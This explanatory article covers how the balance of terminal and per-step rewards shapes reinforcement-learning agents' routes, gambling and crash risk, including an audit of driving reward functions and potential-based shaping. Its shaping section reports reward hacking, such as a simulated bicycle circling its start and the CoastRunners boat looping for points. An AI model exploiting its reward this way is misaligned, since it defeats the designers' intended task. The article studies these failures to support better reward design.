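# How the balance between final and per-step rewards shapes an agent's strategy and risk-taking

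## Two ways to pay an agent, and what risk means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer writes a rule that assigns rewards to events, rather than specifying what the agent should do, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to increase the rewards it receives. This method produced the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and AI companies now use it to train language models to reason.

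A designer can reward an agent for the outcome of a task, for steps along the way, or for both in some proportion. The proportion affects how fast the agent learns. It also affects which strategy is best, including whether to hurry or take a safer route, when a gamble is worth taking, and whether to do a step that earns no reward itself.

### A delivery robot and its pay

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a hospital site. At any moment it is in some *state* (its position, its battery charge, whether the gate is open), and it chooses an *action*, such as driving forward or waiting. One delivery, from loading the parcel to arrival or failure, is an *episode*. The robot can't rely on a fixed list of moves, because a parked van may block the way. It needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it might meet. The *return* is the sum of all the rewards in an episode. The same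 policy can earn different returns on different days by chance, and Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return.

Suppose the designer pays for arrival and charges for distance. Let Z be the terminal reward, equal to 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, and let r₁ to rₙ be the per-step rewards, one for each metre. The return is then

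G = wZ + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

where the weight w sets how much arrival counts against everything that happens on the way. The robot has two routes. The short one, 40 metres through a loading yard, succeeds nine times in ten; the other runs 100 metres along a covered path and always succeeds. For simplicity, a robot that gets stuck in the yard has also driven its 40 metres. The average returns come out as follows.

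| Pay scheme | Yard | Covered path | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for arrival, nothing per metre | 18 | 20 | path |
| 20 for arrival, −0.1 per metre | 14 | 10 | yard |
| 100 for arrival, −0.1 per metre | 86 | 90 | path |
| 200 for arrival, −1 per metre | 140 | 100 | yard |
| 20 for arrival, +0.1 per metre | 22 | 30 | path |

The second and fourth schemes favour the same route because every reward differs between them by the same factor of ten. Multiplying every reward by any positive number multiplies every policy's average return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Only the ratio between w and the per-step rewards matters, and changing that ratio can change how dangerous the best route is, as Russell and Norvig show with a small grid world.

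*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives the same argument for scaling and extends it to adding a constant to every reward, provided that episodes have a fixed length. The last scheme in the table adds 0.2 per metre to the second, and this reverses which route is better because the longer drive collects the bonus more often. If the robot could keep collecting reward at that rate by circling the car park, its best strategy would be never to arrive.

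Scaling the rewards leaves the *best* policy unchanged, but it may affect an agent that is still learning or that chooses with some randomness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse one such agent in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This agent's odds of taking an action grow exponentially with the action's advantage in expected return. If it chooses the yard 60% of the time when the gap is 4 points, it chooses the yard 98% of the time when the gap is 40. The goal is the same in both cases, but with the larger gap the agent tries the covered path far less often.

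*Discounting* is another way to set the balance. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Russell and Norvig liken it to an interest rate of (1/γ) − 1 per step. Its main technical use is to keep the sum finite in tasks that might never end; where every episode is sure to end, a plain sum works. But discounting still affects the robot. With γ = 0.99 and one step per metre, a reward of 20 after 40 metres is worth 13.4 at the start, and after 100 metres only 7.3. Even allowing for the one failure in ten, the yard is now worth more, at 12.0 against 7.3, although the designer rewards only arrival. A discounted terminal reward therefore pushes the agent to hurry even without a per-step penalty.

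### What the designer rewards and what the designer reveals

Much of the literature conflates two questions. The first is what the designer rewards. Raising w from 20 to 100 gives the robot a different goal, so even a perfect learner with unlimited experience would behave differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given environment. The list includes positive scaling, potential-based shaping (which rewards only changes in a score attached to each state), and moving reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping that action's average reward fixed. Increasing the terminal reward alone is, in general, none of these.

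The designer also chooses how much of the return to reveal. Suppose the robot takes the yard under the second scheme and arrives. The designer can report 16 at the end of the trip, or report −0.1 forty times and then +20. The total and the best policy are the same either way, but the itemised report makes it easier to see which steps gained or lost points. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines *outcome supervision* as feedback in which the learner receives the states, the actions and the sum of the true rewards, and *process supervision* as feedback that gives the reward for each step instead of only the sum. Since the task is the same under both, they can differ only in how hard it is to learn.

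In practice, making feedback more detailed usually changes the goal too. When a developer switches a language model from feedback on its final answer to feedback on its reasoning, the step scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second model trained to judge intermediate steps. Those scores may not add up to the old reward, so a solution with tidy steps and a wrong answer may now score higher than an untidy one that is right. If the model then does better or worse, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

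### Liking spread and accepting it

In decision theory, "risk" usually means spread (how far the results of a choice vary around their average) rather than the everyday sense of danger. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (Garcia and Wikenheiser, 2025) gives the standard test, a choice between one unit of food for certain and an even chance of two units or none, which have the same average. An animal that prefers the certain unit is risk-averse, one that prefers the gamble is risk-seeking, and one that has no preference is *risk-neutral*. A more exact term for risk-seeking is *variance-seeking*, which means choosing the option with the wider spread even though its average is no better.

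Ordinary reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, because it maximizes only the average return. *R2L* (2025) adds that a policy that does well on average can still be highly unreliable. But a risk-neutral agent may appear to seek risk because of how its designer rewards it.

Suppose the robot has two new routes. One always takes 11 minutes, and the other takes 8 or 14 with equal chance, so both average 11. If the designer deducts a point per minute, the robot has no reason to prefer either. If the designer rewards only arrival within 10 minutes, the steady route never earns the reward and the variable one earns it half the time, so the robot takes the variable route. It accepts a less predictable travel time, with no improvement in the average, because that route has the higher expected return, which is what a risk-neutral agent should choose. Any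 claim that an agent seeks variance therefore has to specify which quantity varies.

Biologists found the same pattern in birds. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts how Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of songbird, a steady feeder and a fluctuating one with the same mean. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the steady feeder, and birds running short preferred the fluctuating one. The usual explanation, the energy budget rule, is that animals choose the option that gives them the better chance of survival. A bird that needs three more seeds before nightfall will die if it takes a certain two, but has an even chance of surviving if it gambles on none or four. The evidence for the rule is mixed. Garcia and Wikenheiser's four rats avoided the more variable food patch when travel between patches was quick, and became indifferent when travel was slow and food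 harder to get. That shift seems to fit the rule, though the paper describes it as contrary. In any case, the rats got extra food outside the task, so they were never at risk of starving.

An agent could also like or dislike spread for its own sake, even with no threshold or deadline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to model this preference. Maurice Allais added a term for riskiness, based on the standard deviation and skewness, to a gamble's expected utility. Lara Buchak's version keeps the outcomes and changes how much the better ones count by applying a function r to their probability. If utility equals units of food, the even chance of two units or none is worth 2 × r(0.5). With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.5, so the agent takes the certain unit. With r(p) = √p, it is worth about 1.41, so the agent gambles.

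We can't tell from a single choice whether an agent likes risk itself or gambles only as a means to an end, but we can find out by changing the reward. Without the deadline, the risk-neutral robot no longer has a reason to prefer the erratic route, while an agent that prefers more variable outcomes still chooses it.

The spread can also be measured in more than one place. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) distinguishes the variance of the total return from the variance of the reward at each step. For example, a robot that alternately gains 5 and loses 5 has a large per-step variance, but its total return over an even number of steps is always zero and so has no variance. For questions about gambling on a final result, the relevant spread is that of the total return.

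### How GRPO turns scores into training

Much of the evidence on language models comes from one training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, a checker or a reward model scores each attempt, and training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, here 0.433, which gives about +1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. When only the final answer is scored, every step of an attempt receives that attempt's number, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, so training makes a sound first step in a wrong solution less likely along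 with the mistake that followed it. If all four attempts score the same, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight attempts on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems.

Comparing attempts with one another does not ordinarily create a contest, which can encourage risk-taking. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain that subtracting the group's average reward reduces noise without changing the expected update, as long as each attempt's reward depends on that attempt alone. If the reward also depends on the other attempts, for instance through a bonus for being different from them, GRPO becomes a zero-sum tournament in which an attempt gains by lowering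 the others' scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that it inflates the numbers for nearly unanimous groups, such as seven right and one wrong, and the variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Bay and Yearick show that an evenly split group produces the largest update with or without the division, but that dividing reduces the difference between that update and the others, which shifts weight towards very easy and very hard questions. This changes the trade-off between questions but doesn't train the model to favour variance on any one of them. With right-or-wrong scores, the chance of success determines both the average and the variance, and the training objective still rises with that chance.

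*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a process reward model scores each step and each piece of text receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps still to come. This finer feedback also changes the goal, because a solution with more above-average steps can earn more reward whatever its final answer.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical results can establish which policy is best under a given reward, or how much experience a learner needs to find it, for every task that meets the assumptions. A particular training run may still not find that policy. The economics of contests uses the same kind of reasoning for rivals whose pay depends on their rank. Its predictions about effort and risk hold for contestants who calculate well and want what the model assumes they want, so it is useful to study how people actually behave.

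Experimenters can assign pay schemes to people at random and show that the scheme caused a difference in behaviour, but the stakes are usually small and the experiments short. Records from firms and sports cover decisions with real stakes, but employers and organisers choose their pay schemes for reasons that may explain some of the behaviour recorded. Pride, fatigue and people's own feelings about risk also affect their behaviour, and the formula for G includes none of these.

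With language models, a developer can train copies of one starting model on the same questions under different rewards, which an employer cannot do with staff. This gives direct evidence of how the reward affects that model on that task, provided the detail of the feedback did not change along with the reward. Results from large game-playing systems and the leading language models are the hardest to interpret, because their developers change many things at once and publish only some of the changes. A behaviour that appears under a certain reward may therefore have little to do with that reward. These systems do, however, show what happens at a scale that few controlled comparisons reach.

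## How the ratio of rewards changes the best strategy

The delivery robot switched routes when its designer changed the ratio between the reward for arrival and the penalty per metre. It had only two routes, so the best route changed only once. The grid world in Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* is large enough for the best policy to change several times as the ratio changes, yet it can still be solved exactly.

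### A grid with two exits

The agent starts in the bottom left corner. It cannot enter the square marked "wall", and entering either numbered exit ends the episode with that number as the reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time, slips to the left of it 10% of the time, and slips to the right 10% of the time. An agent that hits the wall or the edge stays where it is. Every square other than the exits has the same step reward R, and there is no discounting.

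The most informative square is the third in the bottom row, (3,1) in the textbook's column-and-row notation. The bad exit is two moves away. The good exit is three moves away by a shortcut that passes next to the bad one, or seven moves away back around the wall.

Russell and Norvig give the best policy for four ranges of R. Below −1.6284, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. From −0.4278 to −0.0850, it takes the shortcut despite the risk of slipping. From −0.0221 to 0, it takes no risks. Above 0, it never leaves, because every extra step adds to its return. The next table shows what happens from (3,1) at one value in each range and at the textbook's default of −0.04, which falls between the second and third ranges.

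| Step reward | Best policy from (3,1) | Ends at +1 | Average moves | Equivalent exits if each step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | nearest exit | 1% | 2.5 | ±0.5 |
| −0.2 | shortcut | 86% | 3.8 | ±5 |
| −0.04 | long way round | 97% | 8.4 | ±25 |
| −0.01 | long way round, no risk | 100% | 10.3 | ±100 |
| above 0 | stay in the grid | never | no end | none |

The long way round still carries some risk at −0.04 because a slip can put the agent in (3,2), beside the bad exit. From there it moves up, with a 10% chance of slipping into the exit. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that when the step penalty is smaller, the agent in (3,2) instead keeps moving left into the wall until a slip carries it up or down. This takes five moves on average and can never end in the bad exit. Gao also points out that the start has two equally short routes to the good exit. Even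 when the agent would take the shortcut from (3,1), it leaves the start by the route further from the bad exit, because that route is safer and takes no more moves.

The best policy switches sharply as R changes because, according to a hint in the textbook's *Exercise 17.7*, the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. A policy's expected return is its chance of reaching the good exit, minus its chance of reaching the bad one, plus R times its average number of moves. Plotted against R, each policy's return is a straight line, and the best policy at any R is the one with the highest line. Two lines cross at most once, so a tiny change in R near a crossing can change the agent's route, while a large change elsewhere may have no effect.

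The last switch to full caution happens in the bottom right corner, directly below the bad exit. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the exits give +X and −X. Moving left gets the agent out of the corner quickly, but with a one-in-nine chance of slipping into the bad exit first. Pushing down against the edge removes that chance but adds about ten moves to the episode. Ending at −X instead of +X lowers the total reward by 2X, so the safe method is better when 2X/9 is more than 10, which means X is more than about 45.

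The other thresholds convert in the same way. With a step cost of 1, the agent heads for the nearest exit when the exits are worth less than about 0.6, takes the shortcut when they are worth between about 2.3 and 11.8, and is fully cautious when they are worth more than about 45. Raising the final stakes therefore makes this agent more careful, even if the penalty doesn't grow. Every episode ends at one of the two exits, so adding the same amount to both changes every policy's return equally, and only the gap between them affects the best policy. A prize of 100 with nothing for the bad exit has the same best policy as exits of +50 and −50. Hahsler demonstrates the principle on a small scale in *MDP* by programming a version of the grid in which the final move is free. The value of each square rises by 0.04, and the best move from the start stays the same.

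This assumes that the agent has time to be careful. Russell and Norvig note that if the episode stops after three moves, an agent in (3,1) has to go straight up to have any chance of reaching the good exit. It then succeeds only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a larger prize doesn't give it a safer way to win.

### When a final prize produces gambling

In the grid, the careful route is also the most likely to reach the prize. In some other tasks, caution makes success less likely, so an agent rewarded only for success should take risks.

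A player with 5 chips earns a prize for reaching 10 and nothing otherwise. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked. The player could stake all 5 chips at once, or bet one chip at a time until reaching 10 or going broke.

| Chance of winning each bet | Stake everything | Bet one chip at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% |

The figures for single-chip bets come from the formula 1/(1 + (q/p)⁵), where p is the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. Counting chips shows why the best strategy reverses. With a 40% chance of winning each bet, every chip staked loses 0.2 chips on average. Staking all 5 chips at once therefore loses 1 on average, while betting one at a time takes about 19 bets and loses nearly 4. The player always finishes with 0 or 10 chips, so finishing with an average of 4 means a 40% chance of success, and an average of about 1.2 means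 12%. At 60%, each chip staked gains 0.2 on average, so the player does better with small bets, which increase the total number of chips staked over the game. Half-chip bets would raise the chance of success to 98%.

A player who earns a fixed amount per chip would not bet at 40%, because every bet lowers their average earnings. Both players are risk-neutral about their reward, so their strategies differ only because their prizes depend on chips in different ways.

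However, rewarding a player for each chip gained along the way can lead to much riskier betting than rewarding them for reaching a target. Suppose the player has 5 chips, a 60% chance of winning each bet, no target, and up to ten bets. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, multiplying the average holding by 1.2 per bet until it reaches about 31 chips. Yet the player has a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing and only a 0.6% chance of finishing with 5,120 chips.

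Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when each bet is more likely to lose than to win, *bold play* gives a gambler the highest chance of reaching a target (described in Schweinsberg (2004), *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Shepp (2009) illustrates the problem with a gambler in debt to the mafia, who lives if he repays in full and dies if he falls short by any amount. Bold play remains best when the player must bet whole chips. Sheldon Ross proved that when the odds are favourable, the best strategy with whole chips is *timid play*, staking one chip each time. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds the same pattern in a contest between two players, with an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player is bold and the favoured one timid.

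Statistics LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies* uses one test to prove that bold play is optimal at unfavourable odds and timid play is optimal at favourable ones. A strategy is optimal if, from every possible holding, making one different bet and then returning to the strategy never improves the chance of success. At even odds the two are equally good, and a player halfway to the target succeeds half the time.

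Bold play is not the only best strategy at unfavourable odds. A player with 3 chips and a target of 10 can stake all 3, or stake only the 2 needed to reach 5 and then play boldly. If each bet has a 40% chance of winning, both strategies reach the target 18.6% of the time. Bold play can also stop being optimal if the casino limits the size of a bet. The natural version of bold play is then to bet the limit, or less if the player has less or needs less to reach the target. Schweinsberg shows that this is not optimal at any unfavourable odds when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. Suppose the limit is between a quarter and a third of the target and the player holds slightly less than half. If the player bets the limit and loses, even three wins in a row would fall just short of the target. A slightly smaller first bet leaves exactly enough for three wins to reach it. When wins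 are rare, needing three wins rather than four after a loss is worth more than the small amount held back from the first bet.

These results also assume that the player knows the odds, which a learning agent usually doesn't. But Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies a player can use without knowing the odds that come close to the best possible chance of success, whatever the odds are.

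### The probability at which a gamble breaks even

The player with 5 chips earns nothing by walking away. Many agents do have a safe option with some value of its own, and the designer may want to know how likely success must be before the agent should give it up. This probability is the *indifference point*. It is the value of p at which the safe option and the gamble have the same expected return:

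G(safe) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(failure)

Rearranging gives

p = [G(safe) − G(failure)] / [G(success) − G(failure)]

A self-driving car can make a 10 km trip or stay parked. Arriving earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. The two choices have the same expected reward when the chance of arriving is 50/150, or one in three, so the car should set out even if it expects to crash on three trips out of five. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the chance of arriving at which the choices are equal rises to 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, which still permits one crash in every 101 trips.

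*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) converts the indifference point between driving and staying parked to kilometres per crash, assuming that each crash happens halfway through a trip. With a crash penalty of 50, driving becomes worthwhile at one crash every 10 km, and a penalty of 10,000 raises that distance to 1,005 km. For the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be about 10 million.

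The timing of the reward also affects the indifference point. Suppose the designer replaces the 100 for arrival with 10 for each kilometre. A complete trip still earns 100 and a crash still subtracts 50. But a car that crashes halfway has already earned 50, so its return is 0, the same as if it had stayed parked. The indifference point falls from one in three to zero, and the car loses nothing by setting out even if it is certain to crash halfway. With a penalty of 10,000, the same change barely moves the indifference point.

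A designer can avoid choosing a penalty by ranking the aims instead of weighing them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies tasks in which an agent can get stuck where it can no longer reach the goal. One of its proposals is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal, and to consider cost only when two policies have the same chance. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two versions of this rule. One ignores the costs of failed attempts, and the other counts them up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. In the grid, either version would make the agent fully cautious at any step cost. For the car, such a rule would be dangerous if arrival were the only goal. A parked car never arrives, so the rule would rank parking no higher than crashing, and the car would set out however small its chance of arriving.

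The same work also considers a finite penalty D for getting stuck, but this can make a position where success is still possible score worse than being stuck. Suppose an agent has one action left, which costs 0.01 × (D + 1), has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, and otherwise leaves it stuck. The expected total cost is D + 0.01, compared with D for being stuck already. Raising D does not help, because the action's cost in this example rises with it. The work proposes letting the agent give up and accept the penalty D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D, so the size of D determines how soon it gives up.

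### The rewards in published driving research

Knox and colleagues used the indifference point to check published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score, so under each of them setting out would be the better strategy even if a crash halfway were certain.

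The other two passed this first test but failed the next. For each reward function, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per crash would make driving as good as staying parked, and compared the results with human crash rates. As a very low standard, they used the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, which they estimated by multiplying the age group's crash rate by 37. All nine reward functions fell short of this standard. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

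The figures for human drivers are rough and count only crashes reported to the police, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. One of the nine papers treated driving as a racing video game, and according to the audit, real-world standards shouldn't apply to it. More importantly, the audit covers reward functions, not trained cars. A car may learn to drive fairly safely under a lenient reward if crashing also stops it from collecting further reward. The audit shows that the reward alone would not make staying parked the better choice for such a car when it drives badly.

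How researchers choose rewards may explain much of this. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also tuned the weight on its terminal rewards empirically. A weight chosen this way suits a particular learning algorithm and simulator, but it may not reflect how bad a crash is compared with a completed trip.

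More recent papers still use low crash penalties. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 for success and deducts 5 for a collision, the same ratio as 100 and 50 in the example above. It also rewards progress, with a coefficient of 1.5. If the paper measures progress in metres, the reward for driving four metres exceeds the collision penalty. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arrival and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With these terminal rewards alone, the indifference point is 29% for vehicles and 38% for pedestrians and cyclists. The paper is about safe reinforcement learning, so its reward may not be the only safeguard.

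Other reward terms change the value of staying parked. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for collisions. Penalising idling lowers G(safe), which makes the car more willing to risk a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the opposite approach, a small bonus for every time step without a collision. If a stationary car also collects this bonus, it acts like a positive step reward in the grid, and waiting long enough earns more than any trip.

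*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) instead evaluates driving in stretches of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds, and sets the return for a whole stretch to −5 if it includes a collision or serious road departure. The car therefore cannot offset the crash with progress made in that stretch, and it also forfeits any reward it would have earned afterwards. It keeps what it earned in earlier stretches, so the problem that Knox and colleagues found could still arise on a long drive.

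Lenient penalties have a practical advantage early in training, when a car crashes often. If the crash penalty is large enough, not driving has a higher expected return than the car's current driving, so the car learns to stop moving. It then gathers no experience and never improves. In the earlier example, a beginner that completes 90% of its trips has an expected return of −910 when the crash penalty is 10,000, so it should stay parked. With a penalty of 50, its expected return is 85, so it keeps practising.

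Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that a designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use *reward shaping*, meaning extra rewards that guide learning. They also point out that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. With a crash penalty of 50, improving from 99% to 99.9% of trips completed raises the expected return by only 1.35 points, so a slightly larger reward for speed could outweigh a tenfold reduction in crashes. With a penalty of 10,000, the same improvement raises it by about 91 points. They therefore suggest setting the true penalty at the level real roads require, but starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

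## When per-step rewards leave the strategy unchanged

Knox and colleagues suggested reward shaping for an inexperienced driving agent that would otherwise learn to stay parked. The simplest form of shaping rewards progress, but the agent may then get more reward by repeating the same progress than by reaching its destination.

Suppose an agent on a row of squares earns a reward of 1 for each move towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a further reward g. The discount factor is 0.99. When the agent is one move from the goal, it can step in and collect 1 + g, or step back and move back and forth forever, collecting 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The discounted total from moving back and forth is 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 49.75, so the agent earns more by never reaching the goal unless g is more than about 48.75.

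A penalty for each move doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent loses 1 point for every move, gains an extra 3 for a move in the right direction, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Moving forward and then back gains 1 point overall. Because rewards aren't discounted, repeating this forever yields more than reaching the goal, however large the goal reward is.

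### The bicycle and the boat

This has happened in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

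OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI trained an agent on that score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

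The two cases have different remedies. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach a goal but chose a poor way to guide it there, so better guidance could help. OpenAI used the game's score as the whole reward, and the score did not directly reward progress round the course. A shaping method that preserves the best policy for a given reward would therefore have preserved the circling too.

### Paying for changes in a score

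Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that can't create such loops. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it goes back. According to their theorem, the policies that are best with this bonus are exactly those that are best without it, whatever the environment and whatever potential the designer chooses.

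Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that adds up the bonuses along one episode. If the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next one subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and to every later term except the last. After T steps, the total is

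γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᵀ approaches zero, and so does the first term if the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

If the potential is minus the pacing agent's distance to the goal, moving from two squares away to one now earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and moving back loses 0.98. The table compares the two bonuses, excluding the goal reward, for an agent that starts two squares from the goal.

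| Behaviour | Total of "1 per move towards the goal" | Total of potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 1.99 | 2 |
| Pace to and fro for ever | 50.25 | 2 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 2 |

The potential-based bonus pays the same for all three, so any goal reward above zero makes walking to the goal the best choice.

The cancellation happens in every episode, not only on average, so the bonus also leaves the spread of the total return from a given starting state unchanged. An agent that weighs the average total return against its variance would rank its policies as before, although the variance of the individual rewards may be quite different.

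In a longer proof, Klassen shows that the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This holds for every policy, not only the best one, so the bonus doesn't change how far a policy falls short of the best. This matters because training often ends with a policy that is good but not the best.

The same score can have a very different effect if the designer uses it directly as a reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two methods for a robot that must track a target. Direct shaping rewards the robot at each step for how well it is tracking, while the potential-based version rewards improvement. With direct shaping, a robot that already tracks well keeps collecting reward for as long as the episode lasts, like the agent that never leaves the grid when each step has a positive reward.

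Conversely, no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Suppose a bonus totals 3 more along route A than along route B. If the task's own reward favours B by 2, adding the bonus makes A the better route. To rule this out for every possible task, the bonus must have the same total on all routes from a given start, and Jenner and colleagues prove that any such bonus is potential-based. They also show that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves occurs.

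A designer who also knows the task's own reward has more freedom in choosing per-step rewards. If the agent can only go forward or stand still, and the only reward is at the goal, then adding a reward of 1 for each forward move doesn't change the best strategy, because the agent can't go back and repeat a move.

### The potential left over at the end

Many tasks end, and in those the term γᵀΦ(final state) doesn't vanish. If episodes can end in states with different potentials, this term acts as an unintended terminal reward.

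The gambler with 5 chips and a target of 10 shows how this can change an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the prize is 1, and the gambler can either walk away or stake everything on a single bet with a 40% chance of winning. The designer adds potential-based shaping to guide the gambler, with Φ equal to the number of chips and no discounting.

| Reward | Walk away | Bet and win | Bet and lose | Average from betting |
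|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prize plus shaping | 0 | 6 | −5 | −0.6 |
| Prize plus shaping, with Φ = 0 at every ending | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4.6 |

With the prize alone, the player should bet no matter how small the chance of winning is. The shaping in the second row raises the indifference point to 5/11, or about 45%, so the player walks away. Leftover potential can also encourage gambling. If Φ measures closeness to the goal, a robot that gets stuck just short of the goal ends with a higher potential than one that turns back safely.

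Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, credit the remedy to a 2017 paper by Grześ, in which the potential is set to zero in every state where an episode can end. With this change, shown in the last row of the table, every result is 5 lower than with the prize alone, and betting is again ahead by 0.4. Giving all endings the same non-zero potential also works if there is no discounting and every episode ends. With discounting, a positive potential would push the agent to finish sooner and a negative one would push it to delay.

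The rule also applies to time limits. Developers often end training episodes after a fixed number of steps, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero at the cut-off, whatever state the agent is in.

This remedy removes some of the guidance. Cipollone and colleagues consider a task that rewards only reaching the goal. With zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent stopped one step short or never left the start, so the agent can't use the returns to learn which failure came closer.

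Their own method deliberately keeps the leftover potential and trains two learners. One learns from the shaped rewards and controls how the agent explores, and the other learns from the same experience using only the original rewards. They prove that the second learner still converges to the best policy for the original task if its algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience gathered by another.

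### A looser condition for language agents

Potential-based shaping guarantees more than a designer needs for one particular task. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state the exact requirement for language agents, language models that search, run code or call other tools before they answer. At each point in a task, the agent can rank its possible actions by the best expected final result each one allows, or by the highest expected total of step scores from that action to the end. Every policy that maximises the step scores also maximises the final result if and only if, at every point, all the actions ranked top by step scores are also ranked top by final result.

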